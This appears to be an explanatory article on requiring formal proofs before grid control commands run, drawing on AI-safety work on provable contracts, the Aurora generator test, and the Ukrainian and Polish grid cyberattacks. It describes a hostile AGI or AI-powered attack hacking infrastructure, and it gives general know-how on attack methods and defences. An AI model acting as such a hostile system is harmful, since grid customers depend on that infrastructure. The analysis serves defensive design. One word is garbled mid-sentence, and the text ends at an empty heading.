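# Requiring proofs for electric grid control commands

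## What does it mean to require a proof before a grid command is carried out?

Under proof-gated enforcement, a device acts only after trusted hardware has checked a mathematical proof that the action meets a stated specification. The idea comes from AI safety research, and its advocates want to apply it to any machine that a hostile person or AI system could use to do great harm. The electric grid is a natural place to consider it because people and programs already operate much of its equipment by remote command, a bad command can cut off large numbers of customers, and electrical engineers have documented the relevant physics for more than a century.

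Suppose an operator wants to open a circuit breaker, a switch that can interrupt a power circuit under load. The control room's computers would send the command with a certificate, a block of data that lets a simple checker confirm that opening this breaker now will not cause any outcome forbidden by a written safety specification. A gate, the hardware and software that does the checking, would then let the command through or refuse it. Most of the difficulty is in proving that the command will not cause a forbidden outcome, because that depends on how opening the breaker affects the grid around it.

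### The grid in brief

Each large grid is in effect a single machine spread over a large part of a continent. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), lists four in North America, connected by only a few direct-current ties. Generators in each grid have to produce electricity at the moment customers use it, because storing large amounts cheaply is still difficult.

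That balance shows in the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. The frequency rises when generators put in more power than customers take out, and falls when they put in less. Small changes are normal, but large ones make the generators' speed fluctuate, and the vibration can damage turbine blades. If the frequency drops very low, automatic equipment cuts off blocks of customers to protect the rest of the system. According to FERC, a big generator failing in Kentucky can cause a dip in frequency from Miami to Toronto.

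Operators also cannot steer power down a chosen line. Power spreads over every available path, so when one line goes out of service, the lines around it pick up its share almost at once. A line that carries too much current heats up, stretches and sags, perhaps into a tree, and then it too may go out, which is how a local failure becomes a cascade. Operators guard against cascades with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within limits after the loss of any single element. After such a loss, they generally have at most 30 minutes to get the system back within normal limits and ready for another loss.

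Breakers are mostly in substations, where lines meet and transformers change the voltage. They take commands from people and from protective relays, devices that measure current and voltage and open, or "trip", a breaker when they detect a fault, such as a short circuit through a fallen branch. Often the relay closes the breaker again after a preset delay, in case the fault has cleared. If it hasn't, the relay opens the breaker again and leaves it open. Backup relays with longer timers disconnect a larger piece of the grid if the fault persists.

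### One command, from the control room to the breaker

Suppose a dispatcher wants a line out of service so that a crew can work on it. The order to open the breaker travels through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system a control room uses to monitor and operate remote equipment. Bonneville Power Administration (2019), a federal agency that runs much of the transmission network in the US Pacific Northwest, describes the basic path in slides for relay technicians, and *Supervisory Control*, an article on the trade site Control.com, adds the steps for newer digital substations. The steps below combine the two sources.

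1. The dispatcher selects the breaker on a workstation and issues the open command.
2. The SCADA server processes the request and sends it over a network to the remote terminal unit (RTU), the substation computer that passes measurements to the control room and commands to the equipment.
3. In an older substation the RTU operates an electrical contact itself. In a newer one it forwards the command to a digital device assigned to the breaker, often the protective relay, and that device operates the contact.
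4. The contact completes a circuit that makes the breaker open.
5. The SCADA server, which polls each RTU periodically, picks up the breaker's new status.

Checks already exist along this path. The digital relay can apply an interlock, a local rule that blocks a switching action unless a stated condition is met. SCADA software can also reject a command. *Controlling Devices* says that one such program does so if the equipment has a safety tag, someone has put a switch under local control, another command is still pending, or an interlock elsewhere blocks the action. This is an undated personal guide, so it is weak evidence of what utilities do in general. These checks all compare the command with a few stored facts, without calculating where the power will flow once the breaker is open.

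A gate could in principle be placed at any of the steps. A gate in the SCADA server would have measurements from the whole system, but an intruder who sent commands straight to the RTU would bypass it. A gate at the breaker's own contact would catch commands from every source, but it would have only that substation's measurements unless it was sent more. A designer also can't assume that a person issues every command. *Data Acquisition and Control (DAC)*, part of an architecture study for utility communications, describes field systems that may issue commands without interacting with a human operator.

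### How much time there is to check

An order to open a maintenance breaker can wait a few seconds. Many other grid commands can't wait that long, though some could wait a week.

Trips are the urgent commands, because the fault goes on doing damage until the breaker opens. Power engineers measure fast events in cycles of the current, each about 17 milliseconds long at 60 cycles a second. The relay's processing time, its contact's travel time and any communication delay all add up before the breaker begins to open, and a gate in that circuit would add its own delay. Some of the grid's fastest responses involve no message, so a gate would have no command to intercept. For example, a governor adjusts the steam supply as a turbine speeds up or slows down, and it reacts within a fraction of a second, before any operator could.

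Switching by dispatchers runs on a scale of seconds to minutes. So do dispatch commands, which set how much power a plant, battery or group of devices should produce or consume. According to FERC, operators typically schedule plants by the hour and then fine-tune their output, sometimes through automatic generation control, which is equipment that adjusts plants from a central location. *Grid Reliability During Normal Operations* (2025), a slide deck from the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), adds that a plant's output may also be changed to keep reserve capacity available and to prepare for the next possible failure. A one-second check would probably be tolerable for most of these commands, but an hour-long check would make the grid unworkable.

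A proof could also be required for changes to the devices themselves. A relay's settings determine the currents and delays at which it trips, and its firmware is the built-in program that applies them. Engineers can plan such changes days or longer in advance, so a proof check that ran overnight would cause little delay. It might also be more useful than a check on any single command, since a bad setting affects every later trip.

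### Proof as a condition for acting

The case for putting gates on dangerous machines comes from *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a researcher at Beneficial AI Research, worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could surpass the best human experts in every field, including hacking. They do not expect anyone to make such a system trustworthy by inspecting its intentions, so they rely on the fact that even the most intelligent AI cannot prove a falsehood. If a machine will act only on a valid proof of safety, it matters little who wrote the proof or why, because even a hostile AI that supplies a correct proof has done something safe in that respect.

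Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. A program's author attaches a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. Necula's early applications covered modest properties of software, such as type safety (roughly, that a program never treats one kind of data as another). Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the method to physical actions, using secure hardware that checks each action against a formal specification before it happens. They call this a provable contract. Under such a contract, a DNA synthesiser would not run and a drone would not take off without a proof of safety. A provable meta-contract would govern changes to the contracts themselves, for instance by fixing a voting procedure for updates. A grid would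 need something like it, because the specification would have to change as operators rebuild lines and revise their limits, and anyone who can edit the specification can bypass the check.

Requiring proofs is practical only because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program looking for a proof may have to search through a number of candidate strings that grows exponentially with their length, but a checker only has to confirm that every step obeys the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of the checker for MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics. It is 300 lines of Python, its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof, and it can check any proof in the standard foundations of mathematics. People can read 300 lines closely enough to trust them,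 and they then don't need to understand the proof or the AI that found it.

Searching for a proof is easier when the problem can be split into parts. If a proof of length 2n splits into two independent halves of length n, the number of candidates falls from about 2²ⁿ to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. When n is 20, it falls from roughly a trillion to about two million. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to do both the splitting and the searching, and pointed to a 2022 system from Meta that had proved 82.6% of MetaMath theorems without human help. They conceded that the AI of 2023 could not yet do everything their plan required. The plan depends on provers improving, and a benchmark result from 2022 is a poor guide to what provers can do now.

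Their answer to the worry that checking would slow a computer down is harder to apply to the grid. They reply that an operating system can remember which proofs it has checked, so each program needs checking only once. That works because the program stays the same. The command "open this breaker" also stays the same, but its effect depends on which other lines are in service and how much power they carry, so a proof from last night may not apply this afternoon.

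Refusing a command that lacks a proof can be dangerous on the grid, because a breaker may then stay closed during a fault. "No proof, no action" is a more sensible default for DNA synthesisers and drones, which harm nobody while idle or grounded. Tegmark and Omohundro see a version of this problem. They want the hardware to erase its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering, and they note that an attacker could trigger such defences on purpose to disable equipment.

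Tegmark and Omohundro write that critical infrastructure needs hardware of this kind, running proof-carrying code, and that an AGI that hacked it could cause disaster. They would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories rather than the grid, and then secure the chips that run advanced AI, along with the factories and supply chains behind those chips. Their example of weak infrastructure security is the claim that for 15 years the code guarding US missiles against unauthorised launch was eight zeros.

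Omohundro argued in 2024 that societies tend to act on a threat only after it has done harm. He thought an AI-powered attack that brought down the power grid, the financial system or communication networks would probably create a huge demand for infrastructure that AI cannot break, and he advised having the plans ready beforehand. This political forecast is plausible enough, but it is not evidence that the engineering would work. It would be better to test that before a blackout than during a rushed programme afterwards.

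### The parts of a guarantee

A proof shows that a particular claim is true of a particular thing. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into three parts, and the British research agency ARIA has funded a similar programme.

The world model is a mathematical description of how an action changes the world. For the grid, it would be the equations and data used to predict a command's effects. The safety specification is the formal statement, in the world model's terms, of what must never happen, such as a line loaded above its rating or a voltage outside a given band. The verifier establishes that the action satisfies the specification according to the model. Ideally it produces a proof. Where a proof is infeasible, Skalse and colleagues would also accept a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation.

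The grid looks like a fairly easy case by the standards of AI safety. Nobody has formally defined "harmful advice" for a chatbot, but Skalse and colleagues say that engineers routinely write safety specifications when designing automatic controllers. On the grid, line ratings and frequency limits are expressed as numbers. Skalse and colleagues also note that engineers have built world models by hand where the surroundings are known or controllable, as with aircraft controllers. No equation predicts people's behaviour, but a model can allow for a range of behaviour, and designers can require safety across all of it. A grid model could treat customers' demand this way.

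The guarantee still depends on how accurate the model is. According to Skalse and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is provably safe in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and about 37% after 1,000. The true probability may be much higher, but the proof doesn't establish that. Critics of formal verification for physical systems doubt that models can be good enough for the word "guarantee" to mean much.

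Even with a perfect physical model, a proof depends on knowing the grid's current state: which breakers are closed, what each line is carrying and how much power each plant is making. These measurements arrive largely through the same RTUs that carry the commands. If an intruder or a broken sensor supplies false measurements, the verifier can produce a valid proof about a state the grid isn't in. Tegmark and Omohundro list trustworthy sensors among the unsolved problems and suggest comparing several sensors as one partial remedy.

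### A signature, a permission and a proof

"Verifying" a grid command can mean any of three different checks, and only one of them needs any of the machinery described above.

A signature check establishes who sent the command. The sender's computer combines the message with a secret key to produce a code, and the receiver tests the code against a matching public key. The test fails if someone has altered the message or made it up without the key. This is standard cryptography, and Tegmark and Omohundro include signatures among the things a provable contract could check. A signature check cannot detect an intruder who has taken over the dispatcher's own workstation, because commands sent from there carry a valid signature.

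A permission check establishes whether the sender may give the command. The receiver looks the sender up in a table of rights. The operator of a solar farm, for example, might have the right to change the farm's output but not to open a transmission breaker. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its job requires. Tegmark and Omohundro describe this principle as a cornerstone of computer security that people routinely ignore. Good permissions limit what an intruder can do with a stolen account, but they don't block a harmful command that is within a dispatcher's rights, whether the dispatcher sends it by mistake or an intruder sends it from the dispatcher's account.

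Formal proof can help with both of these checks. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is quite easy to specify that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials. A team could then try to prove that the gate's software meets that specification. But this proof would cover only a computer, not voltages, power lines or weather, and it could be finished before the gate left the factory.

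The remaining check concerns what the command will do. Suppose a dispatcher opens the same breaker on two occasions. On a mild night, the neighbouring lines have room for the extra current, and the command does no harm. On a hot afternoon, with a parallel line already out for repair, the extra current overloads a third line and starts a cascade. The command is identical and the signature and permission are valid both times, so examining the message cannot distinguish the safe case from the dangerous one. Skalse and colleagues make the same point more generally, writing that without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, and not what those outputs lead to. An interlock falls somewhere between the two kinds of check, because it tests only a condition that an engineer worked out earlier by reasoning about outcomes.

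Only the last check needs a proof about the grid, and that proof would not replace the other two. Suppose the specification covers line ratings, voltage and frequency, and an intruder sends a command that cuts off one hospital but keeps all of those quantities within limits. The command could still be proved to meet the specification. Stopping it would take a signature check, a permission check, or a specification that also covered the hospital's supply.

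## What did the Aurora test show about a single switching command?

On 4 March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy site, wrecked a diesel generator by repeatedly opening and closing a circuit breaker. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the test, now known as Aurora, to find out whether an intruder in the grid's control systems could destroy heavy machinery as well as switch it off. Operators open and close breakers every day, but in this test the timing of the closing caused the damage.

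### What happened in Idaho

The generator was rated at about 2.25 megawatts and weighed 27 tons. The test took almost a year to plan and lasted three minutes, according to MuckRock's *Aurora*, an article on the DHS files. The laboratory had damaged a small electric motor in the same way in 2006, according to Control Global's *18 years later*. The 2007 test repeated the experiment at full scale.

More than a dozen times, the team opened the breaker between the generator and the grid, let the generator slip out of step, and closed the breaker again. Zeller (2011), in *Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability*, writes that the video shows the machine jolting, pieces flying off the coupling between engine and generator, and white smoke filling the room. Instruments reportedly recorded torque, or twisting force, of up to five times the normal level. The test damaged both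 the engine and the generator, and the engine was scrapped. Monitors detected no noticeable effect on the surrounding grid, so the test could have满足 a safety specification that covered only the grid's overall voltage and frequency. To prevent this damage, the specification has to cover the generator too.

CNN showed the video in September 2007. Accounts differ on how it became public. DHS officials released it, according to *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011) from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, but SC Magazine called it a leak in *NERC requiring power companies to mitigate Aurora flaw*. In 2014 DHS mistakenly released 840 pages of files to someone who had asked about "Operation Aurora", an unrelated series of cyberattacks.

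A more important disagreement concerns the safeguards. Zeller, an engineer at Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, writes that the generator's relay had a function to prevent this kind of closing, and that the team disabled it as part of the simulated attack. He adds that the engine lacked an overspeed limit and a switch to stop it when it vibrated too much. Control Global maintains that the test used existing relay settings and did not compromise the relays. If Zeller is right, the main weakness was that an intruder could turn the check off, whereas Control Global's account implies that settings in ordinary use let a destructive command through. Zeller gives more detail, but his employer makes and sells such relays.

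### Why closing out of step does damage

The generator's alternating voltage can be ahead of or behind the grid's, and engineers measure the difference as an angle, with 360 degrees to a full cycle. While the breaker is closed, electrical forces keep the generator in step with the grid. When the breaker opens, those forces disappear, but the engine or turbine keeps driving the generator. If the generator was supplying power to the grid, it speeds up and the angle grows.

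If the two voltages have the same size V and differ by an angle δ, the voltage across the open breaker is 2V sin(δ/2). This is about 17% of V at 10 degrees, equal to V at 60 degrees and twice V at 180 degrees. When the breaker closes, this voltage drives a sudden current through the generator, limited only by the reactance (opposition to alternating current) of the generator and of the grid beyond the breaker. The current produces a torque that pulls the rotor toward alignment with the grid. The rotor is too heavy to align instantly, so the torque strains the shaft.

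The torque peaks at an angle of about 120 degrees, EPRI explains. In units scaled to the machine, its greatest value there is

(3√3/2) × E² / (x + xₛ),

where E is the generator's voltage, x is its own reactance in the first instants, and xₛ is the reactance of the connected grid. A short circuit at the generator's terminals produces a maximum of E²/x. That is a useful comparison because the engineering standard IEEE C50.13 requires large generators to be fit for service after a short circuit of that kind.

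On a strong grid, where xₛ is close to zero, closing at the worst angle therefore produces about 2.6 times the torque of the short circuit. If xₛ is more than about 1.6 times x, the short circuit produces more torque. The same command at the same angle might break one generator and only shorten the life of another. Shafts also accumulate fatigue from earlier faults and switching, which makes the exact point of failure hard to predict. In the most severe cases, according to the standard, owners may have to rewind the stator (the stationary windings), or repair or replace the rotor.

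### A specification for one breaker

Engineers don't need to predict exactly when a shaft will break, because they can require the breaker to close only when the strain will be small. With limits chosen for illustration, the specification would be to close only if:

- the angle between the two voltages is at most 10 degrees;
- their sizes differ by at most 5%;
- their frequencies differ by at most 0.067 hertz (cycles per second).

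The right limits depend on the machine. EPRI treats angles of 10 to 20 degrees as acceptable because they put only a small torque on the generator, and *Myth or Reality* (Zeller 2010) gives 15 degrees or less as typical. The frequency difference is also limited because the breaker takes time to close. At a difference of 0.067 hertz, the angle takes about 15 seconds to change by 360 degrees, so a small angle will still be small when the contacts meet.

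This is a very short specification compared with one for the whole network. Checking it requires only the voltages on the two sides of the breaker, and an existing device, the synchronism-check relay, already enforces it. The relay's contact is usually in series with the breaker's closing circuit, so a close command sent through that circuit has no effect until the relay closes the contact. A digital version can detect a mismatch and block closing within three cycles, about 50 milliseconds.

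The relay that Zeller describes also accounts for the time the breaker takes to close. It uses the present angle and frequency difference to estimate the angle at which the contacts will meet. This is in effect a world model of one breaker, simple enough for the relay to compute itself. Attaching a proof to each close command would therefore add little here, though a proof about the relay's firmware could establish that it never permits closing outside the limits.

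However, the synchronism check has to be in the right place. If a breaker some distance away separates the generator and its neighbourhood from the rest of the grid, the relay at the generator's own breaker still measures matching voltages, because both sides of that breaker are in the same separated section. Zeller therefore wants a synchronism check at every point where two parts of the grid could separate and rejoin, for manual switches as well as remote commands. EPRI adds that an older relay may be slow to stop allowing the breaker to close once the voltages no longer match, so engineers should test how quickly it resets.

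The relay also has to be protected from tampering by the intruder. An electromechanical relay has no software for a remote intruder to change. Zeller's alternative is a second digital relay with no communications connection, a different password and separate physical security. A knowledgeable person inside the substation could still bypass the wiring of either relay.

### How quickly a proof goes out of date

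Suppose a computer in a distant control room does the checking instead and sends the close command with a certificate. The angle keeps changing in the meantime. If the frequency difference is constant, then

drift in degrees = 360 × frequency difference in hertz × delay in seconds.

Over a delay of 0.1 seconds, a difference of 0.067 hertz moves the angle by 2.4 degrees, which a careful designer could allow for. A difference of 1 hertz moves it by 36 degrees, far beyond the 10-degree limit. The delay includes the time for measurements to reach the control room, the computer to find the proof, the command to travel back and the breaker to move.

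A certificate could carry an expiry time. If the measured angle is 4 degrees and the limit is 10, there are 6 degrees to spare. The certificate can then last about a quarter of a second at a frequency difference of 0.067 hertz, but only one sixtieth of a second, or one cycle of the current, at 1 hertz.

It might seem that the 1-hertz case can't arise, because the specification already forbids closing at that difference. But the frequency reading can be stale as well. After a separation, the generator's frequency changes at a rate given by what engineers call the swing equation:

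rate of change = f × (Pₘ − Pₑ) / (2 × H × S).

Here f is the normal frequency, Pₘ the mechanical power going in, Pₑ the electrical power going out, S the generator's rating, and H a measure of its inertia, in seconds. EPRI gives the example of an 800-megavolt-ampere generator delivering 400 megawatts when it loses all its load. With f at 60 hertz and H at 5 seconds, the frequency rises by 3 hertz every second. A generator that was perfectly in step with the grid is 1 hertz fast a third of a second later. The machine could be damaged if the breaker were closed then, on a proof based on measurements from just before the separation.

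The final comparison of voltages should therefore be made at the breaker. A control-room computer could still prove conditions that change more slowly, such as whether the surrounding lines can carry the power once the breaker closes. Its certificate could then authorise the closing only if the local relay finds, at the last moment, that the voltages match.

### What utilities did about it

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops reliability standards for FERC's approval, first notified the industry about Aurora on 21 June 2007. It asked owners to take protective measures voluntarily. FERC's chairman told Congress that NERC followed up by asking them only whether their plans were complete, in progress or not being performed (Kelliher (2008), in *Protecting the Electric Grid from Cyber Security Threats*). FERC thought this gave it too little information,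 so its staff interviewed 30 utilities, typically for six to eight hours each.

Almost all of the utilities had made some progress, but Kelliher reported that much work was left and that the threat remained "in large part". Every utility had asked for more information about the attack and the remedies. Dingell was more critical, saying in *Statement of Congressman John D. Dingell, Chairman* that only two or three of the 30 had dealt with the problem adequately. These utilities took part voluntarily, so the rest of the industry may have been further behind.

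Secrecy probably contributed to the slow start. NERC's Aurora specialist told SC Magazine that the organisation didn't have the full engineering details when it sent the first advisory. Kelliher concluded instead that national security shouldn't depend on voluntary measures. Another FERC official told Congress that only compulsion could ensure compliance, and the one utility executive at that hearing objected to the official's account of how utilities had responded, according to Defense Daily.

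On 13 October 2010, NERC sent a more detailed alert to roughly 1,900 owners, operators and users of the bulk grid. It required them to report their progress by 13 December and then every six months until they had finished, but left the choice of remedy to them, saying there was "no single answer" (NERC, 2010). *NERC Aurora Alert Update* (Francis, 2011), a presentation to customers of the transmission company ATC, lists six questions that owners had to answer, including whether the organisation understood Aurora, whether it had a project team and when it expected to finish. In Francis's version of the questions, none was about which breakers could reconnect a generator out of step.

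The interviews predate this alert, so they can't show what effect it had. But in late 2011, EPRI wrote that most utility protection and control staff still knew little about Aurora. That is a poor sign, since these staff would normally set the relays.

### Were existing relays enough?

Some manufacturers sold dedicated protection called hardware mitigation devices. Francis puts the average cost of one model, the iGR-933, at about $10,000 including installation. EPRI describes a device of this type that monitors the generator's frequency for signs of separation and estimates its angle from the grid. If the frequency is changing quickly and the angle passes 40 degrees, the device disconnects the generator so that a breaker elsewhere can close without damaging it.

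A separation is hard to recognise from the generator's side. If the separated piece of grid uses about as much power as the generator makes, the frequency barely changes. If engineers make the device more sensitive, an ordinary change in load may trigger it and shut down a healthy generator. EPRI concluded that none of the detection methods it reviewed was completely reliable. It considered a synchronism check on the breaker the most effective protection against out-of-step closing. Other options were to delay reclosing or to make someone reset a lockout relay before the breaker could close again, but a lockout may rule out automatic reclosing or remote control.

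The trade publication Control Global has been the most insistent that Aurora is a grave weakness. Its *What is Aurora and why is it a risk to grid reliability* argues that only physical hardware can prevent it, and criticizes NERC's cybersecurity standards for not addressing it. According to Control Global's *Why has Aurora become so political*, the US Defense Department took the problem seriously enough to help two utilities install such hardware, partly to show that it wouldn't make the grid less reliable.

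Zeller agrees that standard generator protection can't stop a well-executed attack. But he thinks owners can usually rely on the relays they have, provided they add synchronism checks at the right breakers and improve passwords, encryption and physical security. An extra device that can shut down a generator is one more thing for someone to install or set wrongly. His employer has an interest in this conclusion, although EPRI's findings support much of it.

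Control Global is right that better passwords don't change the physics, and that a check is a weak defence against an intruder who can disable it remotely. But it doesn't follow that every generator needs a special Aurora device. An existing type of relay, a separate synchronism-check relay with no remote connection, would also meet that objection at the breaker it guards.

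## What did the attacks on Ukraine and Poland do, and would a gate have stopped them?

In December 2015, intruders cut off customers in Ukraine by remotely opening breakers at one substation after another. The control systems handled the commands as routine. Customers lose power whenever the breaker supplying them opens, so the intruders did not have to time their commands the way the Aurora team had to time a breaker's closing to damage a machine.

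### 2015: breakers opened from the dispatchers' own screens

The intruders struck three regional distribution companies within about 30 minutes of each other on the afternoon of 23 December, and about 225,000 customers lost power. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) describes these as the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause power cuts. E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, wrote the analysis with specialists from SANS, a security training organisation. They used public reports, malware samples and the findings of a US government team that interviewed Ukrainian staff. That team couldn't review the technical evidence independently, but E-ISAC regards the basic facts as confirmed.

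The intruders had prepared for months. Employees opened emailed Word and Excel files that installed malware called BlackEnergy 3, which the intruders apparently used to collect passwords. They then used the passwords to enter the control networks through the companies' remote-access connections, which seem not to have required a second form of identification. They also learned to use three different control systems, one at each company. On the day of the attack, they took over the dispatchers' workstations, locked the dispatchers out and opened the breakers from the ordinary control screens.

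The intruders caused the outage by using the control systems to open the breakers. E-ISAC found that neither BlackEnergy 3 nor a wiping program called KillDisk, which early reports had blamed, could have caused it. The commands the intruders sent from the dispatchers' own workstations would have passed signature and permission checks. In at least one case, though, they connected their own control program, and a signature check might have refused its commands if the signing key had been locked inside the dispatcher's workstation.

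It isn't clear how many substations went down. E-ISAC reports at least 27 across all three companies, which it considers probably too low, but it also reports 30 at one company alone.

The intruders also tried to keep the power off. They overwrote the firmware of serial-to-Ethernet converters, small devices that pass commands from the control network to substation equipment, so even dispatchers who recovered their workstations could not close the breakers remotely. KillDisk erased workstations and servers. At one or more companies, the intruders had set the backup power supply to switch off, and thousands of calls tied up a call centre. Crews travelled to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which took one to six hours, according to OT Security Notes, a set of teaching notes. The computer systems took months to recover fully.

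A gate at each breaker would have received the open commands, but whether it blocked them would have depended on what its specification covered. Disconnecting customers generally reduces the current on the lines that feed them, and E-ISAC rates the effect on Ukraine's overall power system as low. A specification limited to line ratings, voltage and frequency would therefore probably have let most of the commands through. One that also covered customers' supply couldn't forbid all disconnections, because dispatchers sometimes have to cut customers off for repairs, fires or power shortages.

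A designer might therefore cap the number of customers that can be disconnected, and a cap on the running total would work better than a cap on each command. A cap of 10,000 per command would have allowed the average command, since 225,000 customers spread over 27 substations is about 8,300 each. Suppose instead that each company could disconnect at most 30,000 customers in an hour, and that every substation was of average size. The gates would have blocked the command to disconnect a fourth substation at each company, and the attack would have cut off about 75,000 customers. To enforce that cap, the gates would have to share a running total over communication equipment that the intruders were destroying, and someone would need the authority to lift the cap in a real emergency.

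The design must also exempt hand-operated switches from the gate. Crews restored service by closing the breakers by hand, when many of the substations could not have received a certificate from the control room. The blackout would have lasted longer if the gate had controlled those switches too.

A signature check on new firmware would probably have blocked the files the intruders sent to the converters, unless the intruders had also stolen the manufacturer's signing key. The check wouldn't have prevented the outage, but it might have let dispatchers restore some substations without sending a crew.

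### 2016: malware that gave the commands itself

On 17 December 2016, an attack on a transmission substation belonging to Ukraine's national grid company, Ukrenergo, cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Earlier intruders had used malware to get in, but this time a program operated the equipment and carried out the disruption semi-autonomously. Security companies call the program Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE, and *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) describes it as the first malware to target the electric grid.

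The malware issued valid commands directly to RTUs, according to Check Point Research. It used communication protocols found mainly outside the Americas, but its modular design would let an attacker add the DNP3 protocol to reach American equipment. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE*, an analysis by an industrial security company, likewise concludes that the malware's developers built it as a framework for use in other countries. The link between the malware and the blackout is a strong inference. According to E-ISAC, the Slovak security company ESET analysed the malware and judged it highly probable that the attackers had used it that night.

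The malware's commands would have bypassed a gate in the SCADA server. A signature check at the RTU would have had a better chance of stopping them than in 2015. The malware could put a command in the right format, but it would also have needed the control centre's secret key to sign it. The check would have failed only if the malware was running on a computer that held the key or could get commands signed.

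A gate at the breaker would again have needed a specification that covered customers' supply. A single breaker in a transmission substation may serve far more people than one in a distribution substation, so even a simple cap on how many customers one command can cut off could have blocked the command to open it. But power can often take more than one path through a transmission substation, so opening the first breaker may cut off nobody, and customers lose power only when another one opens. The gate would therefore have to check each command against the breakers that were already open, which a computer inside the substation could do from local measurements.

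#### Was the blackout only the beginning?

The malware also contained a tool that exploited a known vulnerability in Siemens SIPROTEC protective relays. Based on this tool, Dragos researcher Joe Slowik argued in 2019 that the attackers meant the blackout as a first step, and that their main purpose was to finish by disabling the relays so that physical damage might follow.

The danger would have come during the recovery. Another part of the malware deleted configuration files, which would have left operators with a poor view of the substation and a strong reason to restore power quickly by hand. A fault on a line whose relay was not working could then have damaged equipment until a backup relay acted.

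The tool is good evidence for Slowik's reading. The attackers didn't need it to open breakers, and Check Point Research found that the malware was no use for espionage, so they probably included it to do harm. The evidence against his reading is that the relay attack failed as implemented. Nobody has seen what it would have done to a live substation, and analysts have to infer the intention from the code and the order of events. The attackers might have wanted something more modest, such as giving repair crews more broken devices to fix. *Anatomy of an attack* describes the direct effects of the whole operation as "rather unimpressive" given what the malware could have done. Slowik is probably right that the attackers wanted to disable relays, but it is much harder to say how much damage they expected or would have caused, since that also depended on a fault or overload occurring while the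 relays were down.

A gate at the breaker wouldn't have stopped the relay tool, because the tool sent no command to the breaker. It sent the relay a message that exploited a software flaw. Checking only the origin of new firmware wouldn't have helped either, because the flaw was in Siemens' own firmware. A formal proof that the relay's software keeps running no matter what message it receives would have ruled out this kind of flaw. A cheaper measure is an interlock that prevents a breaker from closing while its relay is out of action. It would remove much of the danger in Slowik's scenario, unless hurried crews overrode it.

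#### The attempts of 2022

The malware reappeared in 2022, during the full-scale war, in a version called Industroyer2. *Thrice Is Nice*, a slide deck on the Ukrainian attacks, treats it as a sign that cyberattacks have a role even in open conflict, but also calls the attackers' record mixed. That October, intruders reportedly opened breakers through a substation's own control software. A gate would have faced the same problem as in 2015, because the commands came from a system authorized to send them.

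### Poland, 2025: the equipment that carries commands

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The same day they attacked a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers and a manufacturing company, where they used a data-wiping script that a language model probably wrote in large part. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, published the details a month later in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

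Each farm feeds its power into the grid through a small unmanned substation, where the local grid operator also monitors and controls it remotely. At every affected site, a combined firewall and remote-access device faced the internet and accepted a password alone. The intruders had administrator rights on these devices and could reach the equipment behind them. They then damaged what they found, apparently with some automation:

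- On RTUs made by Hitachi, they logged in with a default account and installed corrupted firmware, which made the units restart endlessly.
- On RTUs made by Mikronika, they logged in with default credentials and deleted the system's files.
- At two sites they deleted essential files from protective relays, which shut down and would not restart.
- They reset serial device servers, which connect older equipment to the network, then changed the passwords and gave the devices unreachable addresses.
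- On some control-screen computers they ran DynoWiper, a program that corrupts and deletes files.

The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska reports no command to open a breaker at any of them. It says the intruders had enough access to put generation at risk, but losing all 30 farms at once would not have made the Polish grid unstable at the time.

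Some politicians made the attack sound worse. A senior Polish minister said it had come "very close" to causing a blackout, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. In July 2026 the British government wrote in *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska's figure of almost half a million counts the large plant's heating customers. The intruders had been stealing information there for months, but security software detected and blocked their wiping program, and nobody lost heating.

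#### The signature check that nobody had switched on

Most of the affected farms used Hitachi's RTU560, and these units could in principle have refused the corrupted firmware. In version 13.2.1, Hitachi had added an option to check the digital signature on new firmware. CERT Polska lists four versions in use at the farms, and only 13.5.2.0 was recent enough to include the option. The older units would have needed an upgrade first. Owners of the newer ones had to turn the check on themselves, and none had.

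Activating it might not have saved the RTU, even though it was the best protection available in the installed software. An intruder who knew about a flaw, CVE-2024-2617, could bypass the check. Hitachi fixed the flaw only in version 13.7.7, which was newer than any version CERT Polska lists.

This is a good argument for putting the check in separate trusted hardware, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, so that a flaw in the RTU's software can't disable it. But the check could simply verify the firmware's signature. The intruders' file wasn't genuine Hitachi firmware, and a sound signature check would have detected that without any proof of what the firmware would do to the grid.

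It would not have protected the Mikronika RTUs or the relays, because the intruders deleted files there without installing firmware. Basic precautions would have helped more. If the relays had been set up as Hitachi recommends, the default account the intruders used would have been disabled automatically. The owner had changed the default administrator password on some control-screen computers. The intruders tried to break those passwords, failed, and left the computers undamaged.

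### The plant that blamed its contractor

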